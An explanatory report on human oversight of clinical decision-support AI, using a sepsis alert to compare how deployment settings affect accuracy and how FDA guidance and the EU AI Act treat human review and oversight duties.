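# Human oversight requirements for AI systems in different deployment settings

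## Why can the same software be safe in one setting and unsafe in another?

Decision-support software gives information or a recommendation to a person, who then makes the decision. Hospitals use it to warn of dangerous drug combinations, to move urgent scans up a radiologist's queue and to flag patients who may be getting worse. Lenders and employers use it to sort applicants. Because a person still decides, regulators rely heavily on human oversight, meaning the arrangements that let people monitor a system and disregard, correct or stop it.

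How well oversight works depends on the setting, meaning the place, users, affected people, data, equipment, staffing and time pressure. Software that does well in a large teaching hospital can flood a smaller one with false alarms. It can also give correct warnings to a ward where nobody is free to act on them.

### The sepsis alert and the people around it

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure that begins when the body's response to an infection goes out of control. *Clinical Outcomes for Emergency Department Presentations of Sepsis* puts the death rate at 15% to 50% and cites a 2020 World Health Organization report of almost 50 million cases and 11 million deaths. Early sepsis can look like many milder illnesses, so hospitals screen for it. Much of that screening is manual. In nearly all the studies that *Impact of manual sepsis screening in hospitalized adult patients* reviews, nurses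 or nurse technicians screened patients, typically on arrival in the emergency department or once per shift on the wards, and then notified a doctor or another clinician.

A sepsis alert automates the first part of this job. The best-known one in the United States is the Epic Sepsis Model, from the health-records company Epic Systems. Every 15 minutes it computes a risk score between 0 and 100 for each patient from data in the electronic record, and staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by Epic's own count, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals between them ran the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still ran the first.

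Epic is the provider, meaning the organisation that develops a system or puts it on the market under its name (the "manufacturer" in device law). The hospital is the deployer because it uses the system in its work. The nurse or doctor who receives the alert is the individual user, and the patient is the affected person. In the American case, the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medical devices. Regulators judge a device against its intended purpose ("intended use" in US law), meaning the use, users and conditions that the provider declares for it.

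### How common the condition is

An alert system can miss a sick patient or flag one who does not have the condition, and each kind of error has its own measure. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the software flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it leaves unflagged. A nurse who has just received an alert needs a different number, the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct. It depends on sensitivity and specificity and also on prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition in the first place:

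positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a hospital runs software with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% on 1,000 patients in a unit where 20% have the condition. The software correctly flags 160 of the 200 patients who have it and wrongly flags 80 of the 800 who do not, so 67% of its 240 alerts are correct. In a ward where 2% of 1,000 patients have the condition, the same software correctly flags 16 of the 20 who have it and wrongly flags 98 of the 980 who do not, so only 14% of its 114 alerts are correct.

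| Per 1,000 patients | Unit: 20% have the condition | Ward: 2% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 160 | 16 |
| Missed cases | 40 | 4 |
| False alerts | 80 | 98 |
| All alerts | 240 | 114 |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 14% |
| Alerts to check per case found | 1.5 | 7.1 |

On the ward, only one alert in seven is right, even though the software is the same. Its 10% error rate now applies to 980 people rather than 800, so there are 98 false alerts and only 16 correct ones.

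The ward gets fewer alerts in total than the unit, but it does more checking for each case it finds. A manager who only counted alerts would miss this. If each alert takes a nurse ten minutes to check, the unit needs 15 minutes of checking per case found and the ward needs 71. About 16 of the ward's 19 hours of checking go to patients who do not have the condition. Nurses who have seen six false alarms for every real case have some reason to take the next alert less seriously, which is how alert fatigue sets in.

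The absence of an alert is less reassuring where sepsis is more common. In the unit, 40 of the 760 unflagged patients have sepsis, or about one in 19. On the ward, 4 of 886 do, or about one in 220. Staff who read "no alert" as "no sepsis" would therefore do far more harm in the unit, even though the alerts themselves are more trustworthy there.

The 2% column is close to what hospitals see. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* covers 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of them with sepsis. At the chosen threshold, the model had a sensitivity of 62%, a specificity of 87.6% and a positive predictive value of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one.

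A hospital can reduce false alerts by raising the alert threshold, but the software will then usually miss more cases. For 67% of alerts on the ward to be correct without any loss of sensitivity, the software would need a specificity of about 99.2%.

The calculation also holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, but in practice they vary too. Wong and colleagues measured positive predictive values from 13% to 26% at four health systems, and the lowest value was not at the system where sepsis was rarest.

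### How data and equipment differ

The same sepsis model can be safe in one hospital and unsafe in another partly because it works from patient records, which hospitals keep differently. The second version of Epic's model gives erratic scores in a patient's first hour if no complete blood count (a routine laboratory test) is available, so Epic recommends disregarding those scores. Wong and colleagues point out that differences in workflow, patient numbers and laboratory access affect how reliably hospitals can draw and run that test within an hour. A hospital with a slow laboratory has no usable score for some patients until after sepsis has begun.

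A subtler problem with the first version of the model was that it used antibiotic orders as an input. Wong and colleagues list this among the likely reasons for its poor results in outside tests. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises after the order adds little, and its apparent accuracy will depend on how the local doctors prescribe.

In April 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national device regulators coordinate, published a draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*. It warns that scanner models, operating systems, patient demographics and local health policies can all significantly affect performance. In one of its examples, a hospital's data fields have different labels from the ones the developer expected, and someone has to remap them before the software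 receives the right inputs.

These differences can be large. *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network* reports on one model for detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, across several collections of heart recordings. The model found 58.3% of cases with a specificity of 99.3% on one collection, and 99.2% of cases with a specificity of 89.7% on another. Both the patients and the recordings differed, so the gap cannot be attributed to equipment alone, but a hospital that had seen only one pair of results would have badly misjudged how the model performed on the other collection.

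Even the definition of the condition can vary. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found that one model's accuracy and warning time changed substantially with the definition of sepsis. Two hospitals that report accuracy figures for the same alert may be using different criteria for which patients have sepsis.

### Who acts on the alert, and how fast

A correct alert helps a patient only if someone acts on it in time. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), an international guideline group, recommends giving antibiotics ideally within one hour of recognition to patients who have septic shock (sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure) or who definitely or probably have sepsis without shock. If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, it suggests investigating rapidly and giving antibiotics within three hours if the concern persists. If infection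 is unlikely, it suggests withholding antibiotics and monitoring the patient.

The group rates the certainty of the evidence for these time limits as very low, largely because researchers can hardly assign sick patients to wait. The observational evidence mostly favors timely treatment. In *Presenting Symptoms and Antibiotic Timing Among Hospitalized Adults With Presumed Sepsis*, a study of 29,647 patients, timely antibiotics were associated with lower 30-day mortality after adjustment for how ill the patients were.

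Hospitals respond to alerts in very different ways. The hospital in *Emergency department nurse-led systematic nursing model for septic shock* has a response team on duty around the clock. A nurse who receives an electronic alert completes a first assessment within five minutes, and the core of the team reaches the bedside within 15. The nurses trained for two weeks beforehand and had to pass written and practical tests. Another hospital could install the same alert without this team or training.

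Who receives an alert also matters. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reviews a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients in which the system put a warning flag in the record and automatically notified a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3. The same review covers a trial at a Thai hospital, where a different alert cut the median time only from 50 minutes to 46. The Thai staff were already fast, so there was little delay to remove. The comparison is loose because the trials tested different tools, but it suggests that the benefit of an alert depends a good deal on how the hospital worked before.

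The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, a sepsis alert, monitored more than 590,000 patients at five hospitals. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. The study was not randomised, so the quick response may explain only part of the difference. Patients whose clinicians responded quickly may have differed from the rest or been on better-staffed wards.

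Limited staff can change which software is the better choice. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) uses records of 85,160 patient encounters at eight New York hospitals to compare sepsis scores under different limits on staff capacity. The usual measure for ranking such models is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The paper shows that a model with a higher AUC can produce worse results when capacity is limited. The AUC summarizes performance across every possible threshold, but a team that can visit ten patients per shift only needs the ten highest scores to be right.

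The number of errors a hospital can tolerate also depends on what happens after an alert. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* estimates that around 40% to 50% of alerts from software that looks for bleeding in brain scans are false when hospitals use it on unselected emergency patients. The paper still describes this as manageable, because the alert only leads a radiologist to read the scan sooner. The same error rate would be much harder to accept if the alert led straight to treatment.

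### How much time and skill the user has to check

A doctor choosing between treatments for chronic kidney disease can read the guideline behind the software's recommendation, compare it with the patient's history and come back to it the next day. A nurse responding to a sepsis alert faces a time-critical decision, meaning one so urgent that the user is unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning.

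Urgency matters because it may worsen automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document for industry, distinguishes errors of commission, where the user follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where the user fails to act because the software didn't prompt them. It says the bias gets worse in urgent situations because the user has no time to weigh other information. The guidance cites only a 2004 conference paper for this claim, but the reasoning is plausible, and researchers have since run experiments on how people review such output.

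Users are also limited in what they can check, however much time they have. The second Epic model combines many small decision trees, and its inner workings are proprietary, so a nurse cannot easily retrace how it arrived at a score of 40. The nurse can examine the patient, look at the blood pressure and ask a colleague. In practice, checking the alert therefore means making a fresh judgement about the patient, and the quality of that judgement depends on who is on duty.

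Part of the skill is statistical, and the evidence about doctors is not encouraging. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight problems like the one worked above. Participants had to use the stated prevalence, sensitivity and specificity to work out how likely a patient with a positive result was to be ill. Depending on the problem, between 65% and 93% of them got it wrong, often with some confidence. On a score that combined correctness with confidence, the physicians did not do significantly better than the students. Specialists and senior physicians did better than residents, who are still in training.

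The study included only 11 residents and gave its numbers as percentages, which people handle less well than counts of patients. Still, the typical mistake is to confuse the share of sick patients whom the test catches with the share of alerts that are right. That would do damage with a sepsis alert, because a user who makes this mistake will trust the alert about equally in the 20% unit and on the 2% ward.

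### What approval of a product leaves open

A regulator can make rules about the software, the person's role and the conditions of use. Rules about the software include its accuracy, the data it needs and the evidence the provider must supply. The person's role includes who receives the output, what training they have and whether they can override it. The conditions of use include which patients the hospital uses the software on, the threshold, the data feed and the number of staff on duty.

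Product approval deals mainly with the software. It addresses the users and setting through the intended purpose and the label. IMDRF's list of what a label may need to contain includes the intended user, any qualifications that person needs, the patient populations and the known limitations. A label can therefore include an instruction that a trained clinician should assess every flagged patient, but this doesn't ensure that such a clinician is working on the night shift.

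The hospital makes many of the decisions that matter. Wong and colleagues found that the score at which Epic's model caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its threshold from elsewhere could miss many more patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Since the score updates every 15 minutes, a hospital must also decide whether to suppress repeat alerts, and for how long.

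Sometimes the software itself differs slightly between settings. All four health systems in that study had first adjusted the model on their own historical data. Device regulators have begun to allow for such changes. In the United States, a provider can ask FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan. Once authorised, the plan lets the provider make specified changes without a new application.

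Software's performance can also change after approval, even if nobody modifies it, because patients, tests and treatment habits change. A change over time in a system's inputs, or in how they relate to outcomes, is called drift.

Hospitals and providers can fill some of these gaps. Local validation means testing a tool on data from the site that will use it, ideally with that site's staff. One form is the silent trial, in which the tool runs on live cases but staff do not see its outputs. Post-market monitoring means collecting and acting on evidence about a product once it is in use.

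It is harder to say who must do this work. The EU's AI Act partly settles this by placing duties on both providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems, the classes of system subject to its main safety requirements. Under medical device law, the manufacturer is legally responsible for post-market monitoring, but IMDRF acknowledges that the manufacturer may depend on the hospital to carry it out and to collect much of the data.

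## Does a human reviewer take software out of regulation?

A human reviewer sometimes takes software out of regulation in the United States, but not in the European Union. American law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if a health care professional can check the reasons behind its recommendations. Software outside that definition needs no authorisation from FDA, and its maker has no duties under device law. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for systems whose purpose is on its high-risk list, and a provider cannot get a system off that list by adding a reviewer.

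### The four US criteria

Congress created the American exclusion in December 2016, when the 21st Century Cures Act added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section takes five kinds of software out of the device definition, including software for hospital administration and for electronic patient records. Decision support is the fifth kind, in section 520(o)(1)(E). A software function qualifies only if it meets all four of these criteria:

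1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements from the body.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and practice guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support a health care professional, or give that person recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
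4. Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them when diagnosing or treating an individual patient.

FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in its decision-support guidance, which it issued on January 6, 2026 and reissued with a small correction on January 29. The guidance is not binding, so makers can take another approach if it satisfies the statute. The criteria apply to each function separately, so one product can contain both regulated and unregulated software.

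The first two criteria sort software by the data it uses. A radiologist's written report counts as medical information, but software that analyses the scan is a device. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, while a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. FDA accepts a continuum between the two. It treats hourly readings of blood oxygen and heart rate as a pattern, but does not raise this objection to a tool that uses daily heart rates. Ward observations taken every four hours fall between these two frequencies, and the guidance gives no frequency at which a series of readings becomes a pattern.

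The third criterion requires the software to support the judgement of health care professionals, including nurses, pharmacists and technologists. Software that advises patients or their families is a device. The software may offer a list of options, even a ranked one, but not a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, because FDA does not regard that as merely supporting the professional's judgement.

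### What a clinician needs in order to check a recommendation

It is the fourth criterion that deals with the human reviewer, and it takes more than having a clinician in the room. FDA recommends that the software or its label supply:

- the purpose of the software, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be;
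- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested it, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical validation;
- relevant information about the individual patient, including any input that is missing, corrupted or unexpected.

The description of the data should let clinicians judge whether the patients in it resemble their own, and the validation results should show any groups for whom performance is untested or highly variable. The recommendations apply regardless of how complex the software is or whether it is proprietary. FDA also warns against information overload and wants the most useful details to come first.

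One of the guidance's examples of a tool that passes lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease. It identifies the practice guideline it follows, shows how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria and reports any expected input missing from the record. A kidney specialist who disagrees with an option can find the step that led to the disagreement.

Example 31 in the guidance, a mammography follow-up tool, does not. It reads a patient's medical record, including the findings of her latest mammogram report, and lists follow-up options for the clinician to consider. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. Nothing about the decision is urgent, and FDA assumes that the user has the time and training to assess the underlying studies. The label even identifies the purpose, the users and the patient population. The tool is nevertheless a device because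 the clinician cannot find out:

- which information it takes from the record or the radiologist's report;
- whether the development and validation data were independent, and how the cases were distributed by site, breast density and ethnicity;
- which variables had the most influence on the recommendations.

The maker could probably fix all of this by disclosing more, without making the model any more accurate. That gives makers a good reason to be open, but it also means that a mediocre tool with honest documentation could, in principle, stay outside device regulation while a better but less transparent one could not. FDA would not have examined the mediocre tool's validation results before hospitals bought it, so the main check on those results would be the clinician who reads the label.

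It is also unclear how a maker can show that its explanations work. The guidance notes that some developers may need usability testing, in which users try the software. Agency staff said at a March 2026 town hall that they had no specific recommendations about what such testing should demonstrate (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026, transcript).

### Why urgency changes the answer

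No amount of explanation will get software for a time-critical decision past the fourth criterion as FDA reads it, because the professional is unlikely to have time to use the explanation. The guidance illustrates this with pairs of similar tools:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
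| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a care pathway for acute back pain from trauma or another emergency |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, to support planning | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care |

The clearest comparison is the cardiovascular pair, in which both versions of the software have the same functionality. The example's inputs are weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for a heart hormone. A doctor discussing long-term risk can check each of these and decide whether the prediction makes sense. If the software warns of a heart attack within 24 hours, the doctor may have to act before checking them. Similarly, a patient with chronic back pain can usually wait while the doctor reads the guideline behind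 a referral, but a patient with a spinal injury may need immediate treatment.

The town hall slides, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), state explicitly that the urgent version fails the fourth criterion in all three pairs. The transplant pair is a less clean comparison than the other two because its urgent version also uses different data.

However, the guidance covers the setting only as the maker describes it. In its examples of tools that pass, FDA writes that the intended professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training". The guidance doesn't require anyone to measure how much time doctors actually have. A doctor with a full waiting room may have two minutes for the back pain recommendation, and the software would still count as reviewable.

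### Why a sepsis alert is a device

Example 11 describes software that analyses a patient's medical information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and sends an alarm or alert to a health care professional. FDA classifies this software as a device because it gives a specific diagnostic output or directive, which fails the third criterion, and its alarm supports a time-critical decision, which fails the fourth. The Epic alert seems to fit this description, although the guidance does not name any product. A hospital policy requiring a nurse to examine every flagged patient would not change the classification.

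An alert does not by itself make software a device. FDA staff said at the town hall that an alert may fall outside the device definition if the recommendation it conveys meets all four criteria. FDA's list of excluded software includes warnings about drug interactions and duplicate tests. Another excluded tool flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug.

The sepsis alert is harder to exclude from regulation because staff have to respond quickly to a specific warning, not because the patient is in a hospital. The excluded examples include standard order sets for admission to critical care, and FDA staff said that an acute-care setting does not settle the question by itself.

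FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for one tool that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotic use. The same tool would presumably fail the fourth criterion if its maker sold it for use in septic shock, because treatment is urgent.

### What changed from the 2022 guidance

FDA published drafts of the guidance in 2017 and 2019 and a final version in September 2022. It has since changed how it interprets the statutory criteria, although the criteria themselves are the same.

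The most important change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Such software still fails the third criterion because it doesn't provide a list of options, so it remains a device in law. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria, FDA now intends to exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce the device requirements. Staff confirmed at the town hall that this covers a single risk score where giving one score is clinically appropriate.

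The policy is sensible in part, because without it a maker might have added an inferior second option just to turn a recommendation into a list, which would not have helped the doctor. But it also removes a safeguard, because a doctor who sees only one option can accept it without having to choose between several.

The other main change is that urgency, which used to count under both the third and fourth criteria, now counts only under the fourth, according to FDA staff. They say the January 29 correction deleted leftover references that did not match. The change fits the new discretion policy, which covers only software that fails the third criterion alone. An urgent tool fails the fourth, so it cannot benefit. A sepsis alert that gives one clinically appropriate warning is therefore still subject to device regulation.

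FDA also clarified what it means by a "pattern" and by "medical information", and added the advice on information overload.

### Does FDA's reasoning hold up?

The guidance does not define "time-critical", and the town hall made the boundary less rigid but no clearer. FDA staff said that the 24-hour cardiovascular tool fails because the doctor lacks time to consider the basis of the recommendation, but that a tool predicting harm within 24 hours does not necessarily fail. Another tool that the guidance describes as time-critical predicts hospitalisation for heart failure from measurements such as daily heart rate and blood pressure. The guidance gives no time horizon for that prediction, which could conceivably be days or weeks.

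There is a decent reason not to set a fixed number of hours. The statutory test is whether a professional can review the basis for a recommendation, which depends on how long the review takes and how soon the decision is due. A doctor may need one minute to check a warning based on two laboratory results and an afternoon to check one based on a large statistical model. But FDA could have told makers to compare the time needed with the time available and document both for the intended setting. Without such a method, two makers of similar products can reach different conclusions in good faith. A maker can ask the agency for a view on its particular product, but the answer does not set a rule for other makers.

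The lack of a definition hardly affects the sepsis example, where treatment is urgent and a nurse cannot easily retrace how the software calculated the score. It matters much more for slower deterioration, such as worsening heart failure or kidney function, where the software might give a day's warning.

Only the 2004 conference paper supports FDA's claim that urgency worsens automation bias, but the agency's conclusion about the fourth criterion doesn't depend on that claim. A nurse with five minutes cannot review an explanation that takes twenty minutes to read, whether or not people under pressure are more inclined to trust software.

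The weaker assumption is that clinicians with time and a good explanation will rely on their own judgement. If experiments show that people over-rely on software even when they are not rushed, the exclusion is too broad. FDA could not easily correct this by reinterpreting the statute, because the fourth criterion depends on what the software is *intended* to enable. Evidence that doctors skip the explanation would not necessarily make the software a device again.

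FDA's procedure for the 2026 revisions is also open to objection. The agency used its "Level 2" procedures, which are for existing practices and minor policy changes and let it issue guidance without a prior comment period. The new discretion policy does not seem minor, because it affects whether a whole group of products faces device requirements. People can send comments at any time, but FDA may not act on them until it next revises the document.

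The lack of prior consultation may help to explain why the guidance left some questions unresolved, though it does not make the reasoning wrong. Of the nine questions that staff answered at the town hall, four concerned alarms, acute care, hospitalised patients or the 24-hour example. Makers and hospitals would probably have raised the same points about a draft, and FDA could have answered them in the final guidance.

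FDA has a good argument for keeping urgent alerts under regulation. Its case for releasing the less urgent tools from it depends more on how clinicians behave, and the guidance contains no evidence about that.

### What happens to monitoring

If software is not a device, its maker has no duty under device law to report deaths or injuries linked to it, or to seek authorisation before changing it. Makers of software under enforcement discretion are in much the same position in practice, because FDA does not intend to enforce these requirements, though it could start doing so without a new law.

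This leaves most of the work to the hospital. It can test the software locally, record errors and write reporting duties into the purchase contract, but device law does not require it to. Drift is a particular problem. A cardiovascular risk score can become less accurate as treatments improve, and an individual doctor is unlikely to notice because a bad long-term prediction may take years to show.

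The statute lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services bring excluded software back under device regulation by finding, after notice and a comment period, that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. But someone first has to recognize the harm and tell the government, and the usual device reports would not exist for that software.

A change of use creates a similar gap. Suppose a hospital buys the long-term cardiovascular tool and begins using its scores to decide which emergency patients to see first. The scores now inform urgent decisions, but the maker's intended use is the same. Since the US analysis depends mainly on that intended use, the hospital could create the conditions that concern FDA without triggering a review.

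### How the EU classifies the same kind of software

The AI Act has two routes into the high-risk class. The first, through product safety law, covers an AI system that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if EU law requires an independent body to assess the product before sale. Medical devices are among these products. The second route is a list of uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit and emergency care.

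In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, the European Commission says the initial test for the Annex III list is only whether a system's intended purpose includes a listed use. The Commission reasons that a human cannot change the purpose or the area of use, so human involvement "has no effect" on whether the system falls within the list. Human oversight is one of the requirements that apply once a system is classified as high-risk.

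The product safety route doesn't depend on a human reviewer either. It depends on the product, the system's role in it and the need for outside assessment. The European Commission counts false alarms, missed cases, delays and drift among the failures that can make a component relevant to safety.

In the draft's emergency-service examples, human review does not stop a system from being high-risk. One system monitors emergency calls and helps the call-taker judge how serious they are. Another picks out life-threatening calls waiting in a queue and alerts a call-taker, who decides whether to give them priority. The European Commission treats both as high-risk because they evaluate or classify calls. A tool that only transcribes poor-quality calls and identifies relevant keywords falls outside the high-risk list.

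A hospital's own decisions can also matter more in the EU than in the United States. The European Commission notes that a deployer can take on the legal duties of a provider if it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. Providers cannot rely on a disclaimer in the terms of service if their marketing or examples promote a high-risk use.

### The narrow exemption in Article 6(3)

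Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider exempt a system listed in Annex III if it meets at least one of four conditions. The European Commission interprets these conditions narrowly, on the principle that an exempt system should not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

| Condition | Example that could qualify | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking the applications |
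| Improves the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Checking completed benefit decisions for inconsistencies | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
| Performs a preparatory task | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome in a particular case |

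Human review plays a small part in whether software qualifies for the exemption. The type and degree of human involvement can help a provider show that a task is procedural or preparatory. Software that deals with past decisions must not replace or influence the human assessment without "proper human review", which the Commission takes to mean a meaningful and comprehensive look at the case. But a provider cannot get the exemption just by requiring someone to approve the output.

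The exemption never applies to profiling, meaning automated use of personal data to evaluate things such as a person's health, behaviour or performance at work, so many risk scores cannot qualify. It also does not apply to systems that are high-risk through the product safety route.

Providers assess for themselves whether their systems qualify for the exemption. They must document their reasons before putting a system on the market and register it in an EU database, where a hospital can look it up. Authorities can later overrule providers and penalize those that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. FDA's guidance includes no comparable registration step when a maker concludes that its software is not a device.

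FDA and the European Commission differ most on software that gives a single recommendation. FDA may decline to enforce device rules for software that recommends one appropriate treatment, provided that the doctor has time to check the recommendation. Under the Commission's draft, a specific recommendation plays a decisive role in the assessment, so the software's task is no longer preparatory. The two positions are only partly comparable because FDA's concerns device requirements and the Commission's concerns duties under the AI Act. Medical software outside the Act's high-risk class can still be subject to EU device law.

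The European boundary is not perfectly clear either. A system that clearly recommends where to send firefighters is high-risk, even though it only supports the staff who decide. One that provides "preparatory intelligence" for positioning firefighters can be exempt, partly because human analysts and a commander will evaluate and confirm the priorities. A provider could describe fairly similar outputs either way. The Commission has avoided FDA's problem of defining urgency, but it still has to decide how much a system can influence a decision and remain exempt.

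Whether a sepsis alert is high-risk depends first on device law. If the alert is a medical device that needs independent assessment, it is high-risk and the Article 6(3) exemption does not apply. Software that ranks emergency patients but is not a medical device can still be high-risk under Annex III. If it ranks them by predicting each patient's health from personal data, it would probably count as profiling and so could not be exempt. Having a nurse review the output would not change the classification in either of these cases.

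### Whether the EU guidelines are final

The guidelines still appeared to be a draft in early December 2026. The consultation ran until 23 July, according to the European Commission's help page for companies, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, from the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, states that there is no formal timetable. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

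The high-risk rules have also been delayed by a 2026 amending law, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

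## What does EU law require of the people who oversee a high-risk system?

The AI Act imposes almost nothing on overseers personally, because its duties fall on organisations. The provider must build a system that people can oversee, and must explain how to oversee it. The deployer must assign suitable people to do so and follow the provider's instructions. If a hospital uses software that warns of sepsis, for example, the provider and the hospital must together enable a nurse to question its alerts.

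These duties do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. A pending revision of EU medical device law could remove most of them for medical software before then.

### What the provider has to make possible

The main provision on oversight is Article 14. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives its five paragraphs as they stood on 27 July 2026, after the latest amendments. The first requires providers to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The Act does not define "effectively", so the provider has to work out what the screen should show. For example, a nurse cannot tell how current a sepsis score is if the screen leaves out the time of the last blood test.

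Under the second paragraph, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. A provider must therefore still meet the accuracy requirement even if a nurse checks every alert. Oversight must also deal with reasonably foreseeable misuse. For a sepsis alert, this presumably includes staff reading "no alert" as "no sepsis", a dangerous mistake in a unit where sepsis is common.

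The third paragraph requires oversight to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The sepsis alert has little autonomy, since it cannot order an antibiotic, but a missed case can be fatal. The Act has no formula for weighing autonomy against risk. To match oversight to the context of use, the provider has to consider the setting, though it does so before the system goes on sale.

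The same paragraph allows the provider to build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

The fourth paragraph lists five abilities that overseers must have. The left column below paraphrases them, and the other two columns apply them to the sepsis alert.

| The overseer must be able to | The maker's part | The hospital's part |
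|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice malfunctions | Test results, known weaknesses, a warning when inputs are missing | Training, and someone who watches for unusual numbers of alerts |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training material and a display that does not present the score as a diagnosis | Practice cases that include wrong alerts |
| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of what a score of 40 means | The share of alerts that are correct on its own wards |
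| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A simple way to dismiss an alert | A protocol that allows the nurse to dismiss it |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | An off switch and a visible notice that the alert is off | Manual screening until the alert is running again |

The provider has to enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 does not require evidence that overseers use them. On automation bias, it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system, and people who are aware of this tendency can still over-rely on the system.

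Stopping the system can also create risks, although many machines are safe once they stop. If a hospital switches off its sepsis alert, staff who have come to depend on the warnings may not return to manual screening unless someone tells them to. A single nurse probably should not be able to switch the alert off for the whole hospital. Article 14 refers to overseers in the plural, so it seems to let a hospital divide the work. Nurses could disregard individual alerts, while a senior clinician could stop the system.

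### The two-person rule for biometric identification

The fifth paragraph covers only remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. It does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as the face check that unlocks a phone. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

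The word "separately" matters because a second officer who can see that a colleague has already confirmed the match may simply agree with it.

The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border authorities are among the most obvious users of this technology, so the exception could cover many of the cases in which a wrong match does the most harm. That judgement must be made in law, however, so an authority cannot exempt itself just because it is short of staff.

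This is the only place where Article 14 sets a number of reviewers. A similar rule for the sepsis alert would require a second nurse to check it. On the ward described earlier, where 2% of patients have sepsis, that would raise the checking time from 19 to 38 hours per 1,000 patients and could delay treatment.

### What the instructions must contain

Most of what the hospital knows about the system will come from the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the provider to make them concise, complete, correct and clear. Their contents include:

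- the intended purpose;
- the accuracy that the deployer can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it;
- foreseeable uses or misuses that could create risks;
- where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups and the input data it needs;
- information that helps the deployer to interpret the output;
- the oversight measures under Article 14;
- any changes to the system that the provider planned at its initial assessment.

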